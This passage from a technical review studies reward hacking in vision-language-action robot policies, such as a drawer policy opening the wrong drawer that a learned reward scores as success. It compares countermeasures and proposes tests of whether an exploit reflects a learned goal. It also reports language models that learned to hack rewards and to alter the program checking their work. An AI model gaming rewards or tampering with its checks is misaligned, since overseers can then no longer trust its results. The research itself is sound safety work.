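### Why VLA policies might exploit their rewards less, or seem to

The clearest measurements above come from small policies trained for one task. Papers on VLA policies more often give warnings, examples and success rates than counts of exploits. This could mean that VLA policies exploit their rewards less often, or that researchers don't notice when they do.

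One possible reason is that these policies start close to human behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic reward checks, mainly for language models, argues that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach the situation that triggers it. The drawer policy could easily reach its exploit, because it already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before training. At that rate, it would do so in about 18 of the 126 attempts in each training iteration. But a policy that imitates people may almost never put its hand in front of the camera. An exploit that occurred once in 100,000 attempts would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in 5,040 attempts, if its frequency stayed the same.

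A policy can also learn an exploit from the examples it imitates. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six language models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true performance only levelled off. With so few models, the experiment doesn't show that the examples made hacking more common, but they may have made it more damaging. Robot demonstrations could have a similar effect if some operators take shortcuts that the reward doesn't detect.

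Training may also be too short for some exploits to develop. In another of the review's cases, the training reward and the true reward began to diverge only after about 250 steps. Recap usually stops after one or two rounds. People also judge each Recap rollout, so there is no fixed success detector for the policy to exploit. A person beside the robot can look behind its hand, but someone watching only the video may make the same mistake as the judges in 2017.

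Under-reporting is at least as plausible. If researchers publish only a success rate, readers can't tell whether wrong-drawer failures rose, because all failures are counted together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording measures of real task performance separately from the training reward, and the drawer experiment suggests also recording the kinds of failure.

### How well countermeasures work

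The most direct remedy is to correct the reward. Gumbsch and colleagues did this by rewriting the detector's instruction before training. A second vision-language model proposed new wordings, and the program kept a wording if it raised

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the detector rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight makes false successes much more costly than missed ones. For the can task, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the detector now missed 31.2% of real successes. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so errors on new behaviour are probably more common.

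The change still helped training. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and about as high as with a hand-written success rule. However, the best wording doesn't always describe the task accurately. One instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because this suited the way the detector processed the scene. People who read it would get a wrong idea of what the detector rewards.

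Another option is to label what the policy does and train a new reward model on those labels. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 attempts at the drawer task, with labels from the simulator. Of these attempts, 288 came from policies run during earlier development, some of which had trained on learned rewards. When they trained a policy using this classifier as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.2 points. Training the same policy on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's worked no better than using the classifier alone. The comparison shows that accurate labels help, but not how much of the improvement depended on using attempts from trained policies.

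Recap applies the same idea by collecting human labels in every round and retraining the critic on the new rollouts. Its published experiments don't measure how much this protects against exploits.

In WoVR, Jiang and colleagues update the world model in a similar way. They train it on 1,500 rollouts from the original policy, improve the policy, and then add 1,000 rollouts from the improved policy. They also start some imagined rollouts near the point where the policy tends to fail, which leaves less time for errors to build up. On a real Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On a second robot, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. WoVR also uses a different video model from WMPO, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new data.

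Keeping the policy close to its starting point is cheaper, but it is a weak defence when the exploit is already common. Luo and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved during training, as the KL divergence per decision:

| Reward and training iterations | Distance from starting policy | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
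| Robometer, 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Robometer, 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Robometer, 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Robometer × classifier, 40 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Stopping training early would have reduced the exploit mainly by giving up most of the improvement. The policy in the last row moved further than any of the others without opening the wrong drawer more often, so the error in the reward mattered more than how far the policy moved. A reference policy should help more to prevent exploits that it almost never produces.

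Ensembles help only if their members make different mistakes. Taking the lowest of several value estimates seemed to help ALOE with unseen objects, but Robometer and RoboReward make the same mistake of scoring wrong-drawer failures above the average attempt. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave these failures an average of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, and RoboReward gave them 0.95, compared with 0.79. Averaging the two models would give wrong-drawer failures 0.78 and all attempts about 0.56, so training would still favour the wrong drawer.

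The repair that restores unnamed objects to their original positions before scoring also worked on the real robot. Policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

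### What an exploit shows about the policy's goals

An exploit is good evidence about the reward because it leads engineers to a situation where the score is wrong. Luo and colleagues followed up the wrong-drawer failures by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's average scores were all below 0.02, so the scores clearly depended on the instruction. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer gave an average of 0.75 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and only 0.60 to attempts that had opened the top one. The scores reflected the instruction to open a drawer but not which drawer it specified.

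The same exploit is much weaker evidence about what the policy pursues. The policy might aim to open the upper drawer, follow a habit that often leads it there, or go for any drawer that is easy to pull. Training on Robometer's scores would strengthen all of these. The policy could do any of them without representing the score, which it doesn't receive while controlling the robot.

An exploit is evidence of a learned goal if the policy keeps seeking it after the situation changes or after engineers correct the reward. An experiment by Luo and colleagues comes close to testing a corrected reward, although they did not design it to do so. The starting policy had been trained on RoboReward and then on attempts weighted by Robometer's score. The Robometer step had raised wrong-drawer failures from 1 to 7 out of 32 in that step's own evaluation. Further training with a reward for actually completing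 the task raised the success rate by 13.3 points but changed wrong-drawer failures by only −1.6, with a margin of error of 2.9.

The behaviour therefore largely persisted under a correct reward, but that doesn't show it was a goal. The completion reward measures only how far the middle drawer opens and doesn't penalise opening the upper one, so it gave little incentive to reduce wrong-drawer failures except by turning them into successes. Other failures fell by about 19%. The same proportional fall in wrong-drawer failures would have been 3.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A separate policy that had never trained on a learned reward also opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, so the behaviour may not have come from the faulty reward.

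In the cube-stacking experiment, Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of two positions, regardless of which cube was there. Training made decoy stacks more common only when the decoy was in that position. A preference for the position would explain this, even if the policy had no preference for the decoy. Engineers could test this by swapping the cubes after training and running the policy again without further training. Luo and colleagues evaluated each policy only in the arrangement it had trained on.

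Moving to the real robot also changed the situation, and the wrong-drawer behaviour persisted. But the cabinet, drawer openings and cameras matched the simulation, so the behaviour would have persisted whether it came from a habit or a goal.

Persistence during training can be misleading too. *Checking the Checkers* describes language models that could alter the program checking their work. Early attempts failed and became less common, but later the models tried again and succeeded. Successful tampering still earned a reward, so training could have revived the behaviour after a few chance successes, even if the models were not persistently pursuing a goal.

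A better test would compare two drawer policies that open the wrong drawer equally often, one trained on Robometer's reward and the other trained to imitate demonstrations that sometimes made the same mistake. Engineers would then train both on a reward that penalises opening the wrong drawer and count how many attempts each took to stop. If the Robometer-trained policy took much longer, the faulty reward would have left something more persistent than a habit learned by imitation.

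Engineers could also change the cabinet without training the policy further. The upper drawer started partly open in the original experiment, so they could close it and leave the bottom drawer partly open instead. If the policy then opened the bottom drawer, it would probably be seeking a drawer that was already partly open. If it still opened the upper drawer, even after engineers moved the cabinet and blocked its usual path to the handle, that would be much better evidence that it had learned opening that drawer as a goal.
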